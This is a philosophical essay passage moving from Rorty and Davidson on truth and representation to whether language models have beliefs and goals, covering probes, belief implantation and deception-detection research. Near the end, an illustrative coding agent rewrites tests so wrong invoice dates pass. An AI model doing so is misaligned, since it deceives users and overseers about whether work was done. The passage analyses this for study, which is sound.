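Rorty appealed to the cautionary use of "true" to answer the charge that he confused truth with justification. A doctor in 1800 might have had excellent reasons, by the standards of the time, to bleed a patient with a fever. Rorty thought that when we call her belief in bleeding justified but not true, we are merely warning people that reasons are only as good as the other beliefs they depend on. He also argued that truth is not a goal of inquiry in addition to justification, because we can pursue truth only by looking for better reasons and have no other way to measure how close we are to it.

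Rorty presented this as Davidson's view as well as his own. Davidson agreed that nothing *makes* sentences true in the way a correspondence theory requires, and by 2000 he agreed that there is no point in calling truth a goal. But he denied that the three uses tell us all we need to know about truth. When the linguist hears "Gavagai", she cannot simply remove the quotation marks, since she does not yet know what the sentence means. Davidson thought she has to find out under what conditions the speaker's sentences are true, and that she can do this only if she already grasps what truth is. On his view, we need the concept of truth to explain how people understand each other and how they can have beliefs at all.

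Rorty could say that the linguist is only looking for a way to predict what the speaker will say. This is probably not enough, because she could perfectly predict the noises he will make when rabbits run past and still not know whether he was ever wrong about a rabbit. Rorty would have to find some other way to explain what it is to be wrong, and his later exchange with Bjørn Ramberg centred on this point.

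### One optional vocabulary among others

In "Non-Reductive Physicalism" (1987), Rorty followed Davidson's anomalous monism in accepting that each mental event is also a physical event, but he denied that reduction tells us anything about what exists. Finding that we could say everything we want to say without mentioning beliefs would teach us something about two vocabularies, but it would not show that beliefs are "nothing but" neurons or that there are no beliefs.

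This removes the threat of elimination, but also any special status for belief. Rorty compared vocabularies to tools. Whether a hammer is better than a saw depends on the job, and he thought the same of physics and folk psychology. He therefore wondered why Davidson put so much emphasis on our inability to reduce the vocabulary of belief to that of physics. Davidson himself came to think that strict laws are no more likely to connect biology or geology to physics than to connect psychology to physics. To Rorty, the special attention to belief seemed left over from philosophers' earlier hope of identifying the vocabulary that describes reality as it is in itself.

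### What Rorty conceded to Ramberg

Ramberg defended Davidson in a paper of 2000, and Rorty's reply appeared beside it in *Rorty and His Critics*. Rydenfelt (2026), in *Remnants of Representationalism*, follows the exchange closely. Ramberg agreed with Rorty that irreducibility does not matter in itself. But he thought that what he called the vocabulary of agency, in which we describe people as making claims, having reasons and getting things wrong, is unlike any other. The argument is roughly this:

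1. To describe something is to say something that can be correct or mistaken. A parrot that squawks "rain" describes nothing unless we can make sense of its being wrong about the weather.
2. Noises can be correct or mistaken only if their makers more or less conform to norms, such as taking back what turns out to be false.
3. To see someone as conforming to such norms is to see her as an agent.
4. So we can recognise people as describing anything, even particles, only if we also talk about them as agents.

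Rorty accepted this. He wrote that "we cannot stop prescribing, and just describe," because describing depends on rules, and only people who talk about each other as agents have such rules. He now said that the vocabulary of agency is privileged "not by irreducibility, but by inescapability". On this view, we cannot put away the vocabulary of agency, as we can a hammer, and go on describing things.

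This still leaves room to give up talk of belief, because Rorty distinguished the "descriptive vocabulary of intentionality" from the "prescriptive vocabulary of normativity", and the concept of a mind from the concept of a person. We use the descriptive vocabulary when we ascribe a belief to a chess program to predict its next move, and nothing in his reply makes that vocabulary more than one tool among others. What he thought we could not give up was holding people to norms, as we do when we tell a colleague that she has to withdraw her result because the sample was contaminated. So after 2000 he no longer treated the practice of holding people answerable for what they say as optional, though he still treated belief as an optional tool for prediction.

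The two are hard to separate completely. To hold the colleague to what she has said, we have to say what she is committed to, and a commitment to the claim that the sample was clean has content, as a belief does. It is much more like belief as Dennett and Schwitzgebel understand it than like Fodor's sentence in the head. The argument therefore gives us some reason to keep content, but no reason to keep the inner states that Churchland attacked. He could agree that neuroscientists have to correct each other's mistakes and still say that their brains contain nothing like beliefs. He could also reject the second step and expect a better theory to explain what a mistake is.

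Rydenfelt notices that Rorty sometimes claims more than Ramberg did. Rorty says at one point that we could not use a descriptive vocabulary unless we could also use a normative one, whereas Ramberg says only that we need the vocabulary of agency to recognise someone as describing things. On Ramberg's version, there could be creatures who describe the world but never discuss each other's reasons, though only an onlooker who had the vocabulary of agency could tell that they were describing it.

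#### Snow and the horse's legs

Rorty also changed his position on truth. He wrote that he had been wrong to go from rejecting the idea of accurate representation to denying "that true statements get things right". Penelas (2026), in *Ramberg on Rorty’s final vocabularies*, credits Ramberg with showing Rorty that he could say true statements get things right and remain an anti-representationalist.

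In *Two Forms of Realism*, Huetter-Almerigi regards the change as substantial. Rorty had previously held that words and the world have only causal relations. He now accepted relations that are neither causal nor representational, such as the one between the word "snow" and snow. Davidson had argued that thought depends on a triangle formed by two speakers and the things they both respond to. Rorty had placed all the norms with the other speakers. He now said that the norms belong to the whole triangle, and that his peers have no more to do with his obligation to say that snow is white than the snow does.

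Many readers have been puzzled that in the same volume Rorty rejected a similar proposal from his former student Robert Brandom, who wanted to say that facts make claims true. Brandom told a story in which Abraham Lincoln was asked how many legs a horse would have if we called its tail a leg. Lincoln answered four, because we cannot change how many legs horses have by changing how we use words. Brandom concluded that there were facts before there were speakers. Rorty replied that nobody would want to talk of facts *making* claims true unless they thought reality comes already divided into parts that our beliefs have to match.

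Huetter-Almerigi thinks Rorty was consistent, because Brandom's facts go beyond all vocabularies, whereas Ramberg never contrasts the world with our ways of describing it. The remaining disagreement seems small. Someone who says that "snow is white" gets snow right will presumably agree that snow was white and horses had four legs before anyone spoke. Rorty can agree with Lincoln and still refuse to add a theory of how the legs make the sentence true. He did not develop the concession in his later work, and Voparil (2026) points out that the concession leaves open which ethical and epistemic norms Rorty's pragmatism is committed to.

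### Whether the view applies to itself

Rorty held that we should not judge views by whether they represent reality correctly, which raises the question of how to judge his own view. He said that whether pragmatism is true comes down to whether a culture without the old philosophical questions is worth trying. He wanted to move such disputes from claims about knowledge to "suggestions about what we should try". He treated even his favourite scientific story, Darwin's account of human beings, in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* reports that he regarded it as one more description, with no special claim to capture things as they are in themselves.

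Tartaglia agrees this makes Rorty's position consistent, but thinks it removes nearly all the force of his arguments. Rorty says that Descartes invented the modern idea of the mind, that causes are not reasons, and that no one can compare beliefs with bare reality. These look like claims about history and knowledge, and readers who find them persuasive do so because they think they are correct. If they are only suggestions, a philosopher who enjoys the old questions can decline them.

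Rorty's concession to Ramberg gives him a better answer. He can consistently say that his claims are true and get things right, since he denies only that getting things right consists in matching reality as it is apart from any description. But we then have to assess his claims by asking whether his premises are true and whether his conclusions follow. His inference that accuracy is useless because we cannot check all our beliefs at once is as doubtful as before.

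### Usefulness and truth

After 2000, Rorty still held that there is no search for truth "as distinct from the search for happiness". He denied that progress involves separating real patterns from apparent ones. On his view, the pattern we notice when we talk about positrons is no more real than the one people noticed when they talked about Zeus, and the two differ only in how useful they are for human happiness. Dennett had proposed a test for whether a pattern is really there, and had described Rorty's position as milder than his own mild realism.

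One objection is that usefulness needs an explanation. Doctors use positrons to take pictures of tumours, while talk of Zeus has no medical use. It seems natural to say that positron theory is useful because it is true. Rorty had an answer to this, since the word "true" adds little here. We could say instead that the scanners work because positrons meet electrons in the patient's body and produce gamma rays, which the machine detects. But this explanation is about positrons and electrons, not happiness, so if we accept it, we have a reason to take positrons more seriously than Zeus besides the fact that talking about them has made people happier. Rorty could reply, correctly, that the explanation is itself positron talk, but we have no better way to explain how a scanner works.

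Rorty also compared vocabularies to an anteater's snout, which is useful without representing anything. The comparison supports his view less than it seems to. A biologist can explain why a long snout is useful by describing where ants live and how the snout reaches them. We can ask for a similar explanation of why a vocabulary is useful, and if people use the vocabulary to make predictions, the explanation will often be that its sentences describe things accurately.

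Rorty's final position depends on a distinction between choosing a vocabulary, which we do based on our purposes, and choosing a theory within it, which we do based on the evidence. In a related objection, Rydenfelt argues that there is no such distinction. Quine said that physical objects and Homer's gods are both posits, and that physical objects are better posits because they help us organise experience. He also considered it a scientific error to believe in the gods. On this view, evidence about what works is already evidence about what to believe, and the vocabularies that predict best have an advantage from the start.

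This raises Churchland's question about belief again. Ramberg thought that we use the vocabulary of agency to recognise ourselves in other people and to resist treating them as objects to manage. That may be a good reason to keep using it. But we also use it to predict what people will do, and its success at that needs explaining. Perhaps people have inner states with the right content, or perhaps only the right dispositions. Rorty would advise us not to ask which. The example of Blockhead suggests that this is bad advice, since we could predict that machine's behaviour just as well by attributing beliefs to it.

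### Representations in the head

Many cognitive scientists explain behaviour by inner representations, such as the map a rat uses to find food. Rorty did not think that anti-representationalism ruled these out. If it did, it would conflict with a large part of a working science. In 1979, he defended psychologists' talk of inner representations against followers of Wittgenstein who thought it confused. He said that Fodor's language of thought has nothing to do with the picture of the mind as a mirror that he was attacking, because Fodor's theory gives us no way to raise the sceptical question of how well our representations as a whole match reality.

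That is a reasonable reply, but it gives accuracy a larger role in explanation than his argument against representation suggests. An experimenter who moves a wall in the maze can compare the rat's outdated map with the new layout. She describes both in her own vocabulary and has no access to the maze apart from any description, but the mismatch still explains why the rat runs into the wall. The map's accuracy also doesn't depend on whether other rats accept it, since rats do not ask each other for reasons. So philosophers may not need inner representations to explain how people justify their claims, but scientists may still need them to explain how animals find their way.

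The philosopher Huw Price has offered a way to keep both points. In his seminar notes *Naturalism Week 12*, Brandom (2006) groups Price with Rorty and Ramberg because all three want natural and intentional vocabularies to coexist, and reject the demand that everything must have a place in the world as natural science describes it. But Price thinks Rorty was too quick to give up the word "representation", which covers two notions. Price called these e-representation and i-representation in *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013).

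An e-representation (for "environment") has the function of varying with something outside it. Examples are the position of a fuel gauge's needle and whatever state of the frog's eye responds to small dark moving things. An i-representation (for "internal") counts as a representation because of its role within a system of thought or language. The claim that it will rain is an i-representation because people can assert it, deny it, give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it. The needle's position is not an i-representation, because nothing follows from it as a conclusion until someone reads the gauge.

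According to Price, philosophers have assumed that whatever is a representation in one sense must also be one in the other. They notice that "cruelty is wrong" behaves like any other claim in an argument, and conclude that it must track something in the environment. When they cannot find that thing, they suppose that it exists outside nature, or say that the claim is false or not really a claim. Price thinks they should have asked what people use such claims for. Some claims may serve to track the environment, while others serve to guide choices or express how confident we are.

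The report that the woman believes it will rain is an i-representation, since the neighbour can defend it and infer from it that she will take her umbrella. This does not imply that the word "believes" has the job of tracking a particular kind of state in her head. An eliminativist who fails to find that kind of state would therefore also have to show that the report's function is to track it before concluding that the report is false. Neither Price's distinction nor Rorty's arguments settle whether the report has that function.

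The two notions are also less clearly separate in the belief itself. When the woman looks at a black sky, she goes into a state that varies with the weather and that she can use in reasoning. Dretske and Millikan would say that she can use it in reasoning, with the content it has, only because the state, or the concepts it involves, has something like this connection to the weather. Price has given a reason to doubt that this holds for everything we can assert, but it remains plausible for beliefs about clouds and walls, where a mistake soon shows up in what people do.

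## Whether AI systems have beliefs

A language model can produce the sentence "It will rain this afternoon", give reasons for it and draw conclusions from it, although it has never seen a cloud. In Price's terms, its output contains i-representations, but it is unclear whether anything inside it is an e-representation of the weather. Whether such a system believes anything depends partly on how it works and partly on which account of belief we apply.

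A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and changes these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a process called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The last token's vector in the final layer determines the probabilities. To produce a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The vectors, or activations, last only as long as the run, but the weights that govern these steps are set in training and kept between runs. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, adjusting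 the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a chatbot, they then adjust the weights further to favour answers that people or other models rate highly.

Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model does not "really" know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system achieves it. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, yet people evolved to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, keeping track of who was in the library might help a model predict the next line of a detective story. This reply shows only that a language model could have beliefs, and we need an account of belief to say whether any does.

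### Names that nobody had used before

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add that on such a view models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the result "bibliotechnism". They begin by defending it with the example of a photocopied biography, which refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to what the author wrote, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. They call this kind of meaning derivative.

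The meaning of new sentences is harder to explain. If a program picks words at random and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence is meaningless, like one blown into the sand by the wind. But if a program takes this sentence from a book and swaps in another name, to give "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false, so it must mean something. It has meaning because it keeps the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models reliably produce text that a reader could understand because they learned from such text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

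The harder problem comes from new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts. It produced an account of "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In a case that they consider stronger, a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

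1. The new names refer to something.
2. They do not inherit their reference from earlier uses, because nobody had used them for these things.
3. On the standard theory, someone can introduce a name only by intending to use it for a particular thing.
4. No human being supplies the intention.
5. So we have some evidence that the model has intentions, and with them beliefs and desires.

To support the fourth step, they consider who might supply the relevant intention. The raters who help to train chatbots seem unnecessary, because models without this training could probably do the task too. The developers might have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user might have no relevant intention, since another program could have generated the prompt at random. The readers' understanding does not seem to be enough either. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before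 rain, with a croak that sounded like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would still not be a word.

Lederman and Mahowald admit that a bibliotechnist could deny that the new names refer, and have some sympathy with this. Alternatively, the names might refer without the intention. Suppose a court's computer replaces each witness's name in a report with an invented one. The invented name refers to the witness because it replaced a name that already did. The court's staff presumably intended this, but the invented name would seem to refer even if someone had started the program by accident, as with the photocopier. "Marion Starlight" might get its reference from "Robespierre" in a similar way. This explanation doesn't work for the picture, whose parts had no earlier names.

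Interpretivists have a more direct reason to ascribe beliefs to language models. On Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretivism, a system has beliefs if the hypothesis that it does is accurate, makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to use but doesn't help us make predictions, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple will want to fall. If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for some facts about Lu, it may reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could predict this by supposing that the model believes what we told it and knows something about professors. An explanation in terms of its weights would be correct, but far too long to use.

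Errors do not rule out ascribing beliefs to a model. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu kept contradicting each other, ascribing the belief would no longer help us predict them. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretivists can reasonably ascribe beliefs to models on these grounds. They add that doing so implies nothing about consciousness, and little about intelligence, since on many views fish have beliefs too.

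### Davidson on machines

Lederman and Mahowald count Davidson as an interpretivist, but he set stricter conditions for machines. In "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both from 1990, he required a machine to have a history of communication and to interact causally with a world it shares with its interpreters. He accepted outward behaviour as evidence, but thought typed words alone gave Turing's judge too little of it. The judge knows what the words mean in English, but to find out whether the machine means anything by them, she has to know how its use of them is connected with things. Quine's linguist could begin to translate "Gavagai" only because she and the speaker could both see the rabbit.

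Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related point in 2020 with a story about a very intelligent octopus. It taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other. One of them then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus, which has never seen anything on the islands, could not understand the description.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are not sure what the octopus can represent. They point out that a causal connection can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model. The thing represented need not even cause its representation. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, and low pressure causes both. A clever enough octopus might also hypothesise about what kind of world would produce such messages, as physicists did about atoms.

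These are good replies to someone who demands only some causal connection with cats, but Davidson also wanted the machine and its interpreter to respond to the same things and to each other. A model that learned only from text has never been in that situation. But many current systems process images as well as text, and some control robots. PaLM-E, which Google built in 2023, could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter when a user asked for it. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, shares at least a small environment with its user. Both can respond to a failed test, and either can correct the other about why it failed.

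The requirement of a history, which Swampman fails, is harder for such agents to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones. Training is a kind of history, but it consists mostly of adjustments to fit text that people wrote for each other. Davidson allowed that Swampman would acquire thoughts as he dealt with people and things. By the same reasoning, an agent could acquire them, though it is unclear how much experience this would take and whether one session could provide it.

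### What researchers have found inside

Block's table of answers suggested that a believer's answers must agree because of something in the believer. To find out whether a language model meets this requirement, we have to look inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein do this for five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

| Condition | Evidence that models meet it | Reason for doubt |
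|---|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | A program can read the position in a board game off a model's activations | The program may find information that the model does not use |
| These states affect behaviour | Changing the activations changes the moves that the model predicts | The model may rely on a large collection of special rules |
| They interact roughly as folk psychology describes | GPT-4 judged what counts as a mop much as people do, giving more weight to its form than to its maker's purpose | A model that has learned that A is B may fail to complete "B is…" |
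| Their structure matches what they represent | A model's activations for places roughly form a map | Different things can have the same structure |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps weights that reduce errors | It may select only for predicting text |

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that receives only the model's activations, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

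This does not yet show that the model represents the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the position from that list. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activations that the probe used to identify a square's colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have reached that position. They also left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four opening moves, about a quarter of possible games, and the model did equally well on those games. Later work suggests that the model chooses moves using thousands of special rules, which makes its reasoning less like a person's, but those rules still start from the position on the board.

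It is harder to say what such states are about in a model that has learned from ordinary text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for theories like Millikan's to apply. If so, we face the same problem as with the frog. A state that helps a model complete sentences about Paris might be about the city, or only about what people write about it. What people write usually matches the facts, just as the small dark moving things a frog sees are usually flies. The two differ where people commonly repeat a mistake, and training on their text then rewards the model for predicting the mistake. This problem does not arise for the Othello model, because the lists it was trained on contained only legal moves.

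Representing something is also not enough for believing it. A novelist represents her heroine's journey in detail without believing that anyone made it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have representations, but that it is still an open question whether the models are disposed to act as belief and desire require.

### Looking for a mark of truth

If a system treats some of its representations as true and others as false, it comes closer to having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why we can't discover this in language models by the usual methods. To find out how likely someone thinks rain is, economists can pay her according to her forecast. If she announces a probability of x, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Suppose that she really thinks the probability is p. The amount she expects to receive is then

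p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p + p² − (x − p)²,

which is largest when x = p, so it pays her to be honest. A language model can't receive the money, and we don't know whether it would want it. On the other hand, we can inspect and alter every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for an inner representation of truth, by which they mean that the model tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags in working out what to produce. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

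- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right about matters on which we would expect the system to be right.
- **Coherence:** the tags fit together. For example, a sentence and its negation do not both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same tag works across subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- **Use:** the tag helps to determine the output.

Researchers have mostly tested these conditions with probes. They give a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and train a probe to classify them as true or false from the model's activations. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a successful probe on sentences without negations, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on sentences containing "not", so it was not detecting truth in general.

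Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with larger models. Their probes, trained on one set of sentences, also worked on others, and they could make a model treat a false statement as true by shifting its activations in a particular direction. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that distinguishes true from false sentences in general and another that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. These results are evidence of accuracy and uniformity, and to some extent of coherence. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence about use is still unclear.

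Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also warn that a probe trained on true and false sentences may have found something other than truth, such as what experts widely believe. Some newer methods rely less on the researcher's labels. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into simpler components without being given a property to look for. In 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. But someone still has to decide whether a component or an answer corresponds to truth or to expert opinion, which requires cases where the two differ.

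### Changing one fact at a time

Experimenters can also try to give a model a belief. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed individual facts in a model by slightly altering the weights of one layer. After such a change, the model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". A slower method is to train the model further on many documents written as if a false claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of implanting a claim in a model: altering its weights directly and training it on documents. They checked whether the model used the claim in questions several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether probes found the claim represented in the same way as ordinary facts. Altering weights did not work well. Training on documents often did, but it was less effective for claims that conflict with basic knowledge about the world.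 Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that experimenters cannot assume a model believes what they tried to implant.

The test with distant questions resembles the test Mrs. T failed. She could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was dead. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but tells tourists to take the Paris metro to it has at most acquired a sentence about Rome, not a belief about where the tower is.

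These experiments bear less directly than one might expect on propositional modularity, the requirement that each belief be separate and play its own causal role. Changing one fact with a small alteration does not show that the model had stored that fact separately, as we saw with "Fish have eggs" in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A. And an alteration that changed only one answer would be poor evidence of belief, because people who come to believe something usually change their minds about other things too.

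There is better evidence about separate causal roles. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its outputs. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a component for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced that component with one for California, it produced "Sacramento". Experimenters can sometimes find out which intermediate states a language model used to reach its answer. Such evidence seemed to be missing in Clouseau's case, where nothing in a network like Network A could show whether he had relied on the train or the hotel.

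This makes it harder to argue that nothing in a large network could play a belief's causal role, but it does not show that the model has separate beliefs. The researchers traced these steps in a simplified replacement for the model, which may not match the original in every respect. They also found a component for Texas, not for the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. The difference matters because, as Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

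### Beliefs that change with the role

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs, because a slight change in a question's wording can produce a very different answer. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about research on detecting lies. Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and count it as lying if it contradicts this in another. But the second conversation may have changed the belief, or the model may be playing a part.

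Smith and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified papers under the White House, and after an incident the President asks whether the papers are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied that they were, but included stage directions such as snapping to attention. When the researchers asked what kind of person would write such prompts, its most common answer was an AI safety researcher. It had apparently taken the prompt as fiction. In the other case, the prompt stated that the model was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity unless the researchers gave it strong evidence against it or used something close to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training. Prompts that asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that the plain statement had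 probably changed what the model believed about itself.

Changing one's mind for a reason is part of having beliefs, so Gemini could have beliefs even though it changes its mind so easily. A patient who wakes with no memory and hears from a nurse that her name is Anna will believe it. Gemini has little to go on besides its training and the prompt, so accepting a plausible statement about its name is not obviously irrational. It would count more strongly against belief if the model changed its answer because someone reworded the question. The reply about the President's papers is no evidence either way, since actors say false things and still have beliefs.

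Another response, suggested by Goldstein and Levinstein, is that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one has beliefs about a chess game and another about a poem. Contradictions between conversations would then be no worse than disagreements between people. This fits what a model picks up during a conversation, which is lost when the next one starts. It fits general knowledge less well, because every conversation relies on the same weights for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and it would be odd to count this as millions of separate beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the opposite view, that a single agent has stable beliefs but does not always say what it believes. This view can explain any contradiction, so it needs independent evidence, perhaps from inside the model.

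Perhaps, then, "the model" is a poor choice of subject when we ascribe beliefs. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief about Paris, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. In a network, the weights would hold the dispositional attitudes and the activations would hold the occurrent ones. We could say that a model has a standing belief about Paris if its weights produce the right states across conversations, that an instance believes what its conversation has led it to rely on, and that the agent under the White House is only a character. This seems better than treating all three as one unstable believer. It doesn't settle cases in which rewording a question changes the answer within a single conversation. For those, it may be best to say, as Schwitzgebel does of Juliet, that neither "it believes this" nor "it doesn't" is quite right.

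Smith and colleagues also explain why these cases are hard to settle. We usually work out what an animal believes from what it does and what it wants, and we can guess that it wants food or safety. We are unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, its words are also its only actions, so we can't catch it acting against what it says. A coding agent is easier to judge because its actions can conflict with its words, as when it reports that a file is safe to delete and then backs it up.

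### Whether its words mean anything

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye think that we should not take the words themselves for granted. They argue that the outputs of language models are meaningless because the intentions that meaning requires are absent. The argument has a simple structure:

1. For a string of words to mean something on a particular occasion, whoever produces it must have certain intentions.
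2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So their outputs mean nothing.

If this is right, someone reading a model's answer about Lu is like someone reading a sentence in the sand. She can understand the words and even learn something from them, but nobody has told her anything. The argument would also remove much of the evidence that the model has beliefs, because interpretivists start from what it appears to say.

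The first premise is plausible for speech but too strong as a general claim. An accidental photocopy is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that whoever wrote the original had the intention, but then models' new sentences could also inherit meaning from old ones, as they do on Lederman and Mahowald's account. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen note that people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and suggest that language models may belong to it too. On either view, an output could be meaningful even if the model meant nothing by it. The second premise also needs an argument that does not just assume that models have no minds.

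In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) start from the observation that systems like ChatGPT answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and making a suggestion involves intending to make it. They conclude that such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. They refuse to start from a theory of belief. They also refuse to start from the fact that a model is "just" a predictor of words, since one could equally describe a person as just a collection of cells. They add that people make mistakes and reason badly, yet we still take them to have beliefs.

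One worry is that people said the same of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Cappelen and Dever answer that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make two objections. Models can become less accurate in long conversations, and even if they stayed consistent, that might only strengthen the illusion. The second objection seems more important, since Block's table would also keep up the impression through a long conversation.

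Cappelen and Dever's approach resembles Lycan's defence of the claim that Granny wants a beer. They are surer that ChatGPT answered the question than of any theory that implies it didn't. But people have relied on claims like the one about Granny throughout human history, and have had only a few years' experience with chatbots. We also say that a calculator gives the answer to a sum, without inferring that it knows any arithmetic. So it matters whether "answer" means the same thing when applied to ChatGPT as when applied to a person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it does not. Neither side can settle this by pointing to the conversation, because they agree about which words it contains.

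### Attitudes without the folk categories

Chalmers hopes to make progress without deciding whether models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. He wants researchers to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. These explanations must identify the attitude as well as the proposition. Suppose a system represents people from some group as often being refused loans. If this is part of its model of the world, it may only be representing an existing injustice, but if it is a goal, the system may be about to discriminate against them. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

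The log records what Chalmers calls generalised propositional attitudes, which need not be beliefs or desires. He uses the broader term because he accepts the Churchlands' point that belief and desire are crude categories, and expects that researchers may have to design better ones. Generalised attitudes include probabilities and the states of a mouse that has a map of its surroundings, even though no sentence expresses the content of those states very well. Even a thermostat has them, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. People who deny that AI systems have minds can accept this, since having a model or a goal in this sense does not require a mind.

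Chalmers's proposal is closer to revising folk psychology than to eliminating it. He keeps the idea of a state with content that affects behaviour in a characteristic way, and gives up only the assumption that we already have a word for every such state. The drawback is that we can predict little else about a thermostat's behaviour from its "attitude". A generalised attitude is worth including in the log only if someone has worked out its role in the system, and much of the disagreement over whether a model has beliefs is about what that role is.

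Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence alone cannot show whether a language model has beliefs. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the whole defence on that basis, without believing it. Both states affect behaviour, can concern any subject and have to be fairly consistent, so a representation in a language model could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell whether the barrister believes her client is innocent, we would look at what she says to her husband at home, or whether she would lend her client money.

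A probe trained on labelled sentences can't make this distinction, because the labels mark only which sentences are true. Friedman and Duede recommend studying how a system behaves in many settings, and using the internal methods as part of that work. For example, researchers could keep the evidence about a file the same and vary how much damage deleting it would do. If the state they had identified as the belief that the file is unused disappeared whenever the stakes were high, it would look more like an acceptance.

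This does not make Chalmers's project impossible. He takes his statement of the problem from David Lewis, who imagined trying to understand a man called Karl: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The physical facts about Karl include what he does and would do, as well as what is in his head. Researchers know every weight in a language model, but they don't yet know how it would behave in most of the situations where people will use it, so they have only part of P.

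## Whether AI systems have goals, and which words to use for them

We can't easily establish what a language model believes, partly because we don't know what it wants, if anything. Researchers also use the word "goal" for at least four different things, which adds to the difficulty.

### Four things called a goal

Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes automated tests. A customer then asks the agent to correct the dates on her invoices. The agent tries, fails, and rewrites the tests so they accept the wrong dates.

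| What "goal" can mean | In this example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective: what training rewarded | Passing the tests | Ask the developers |
| Instruction: what the prompt asks for | Correct dates | Read the prompt |
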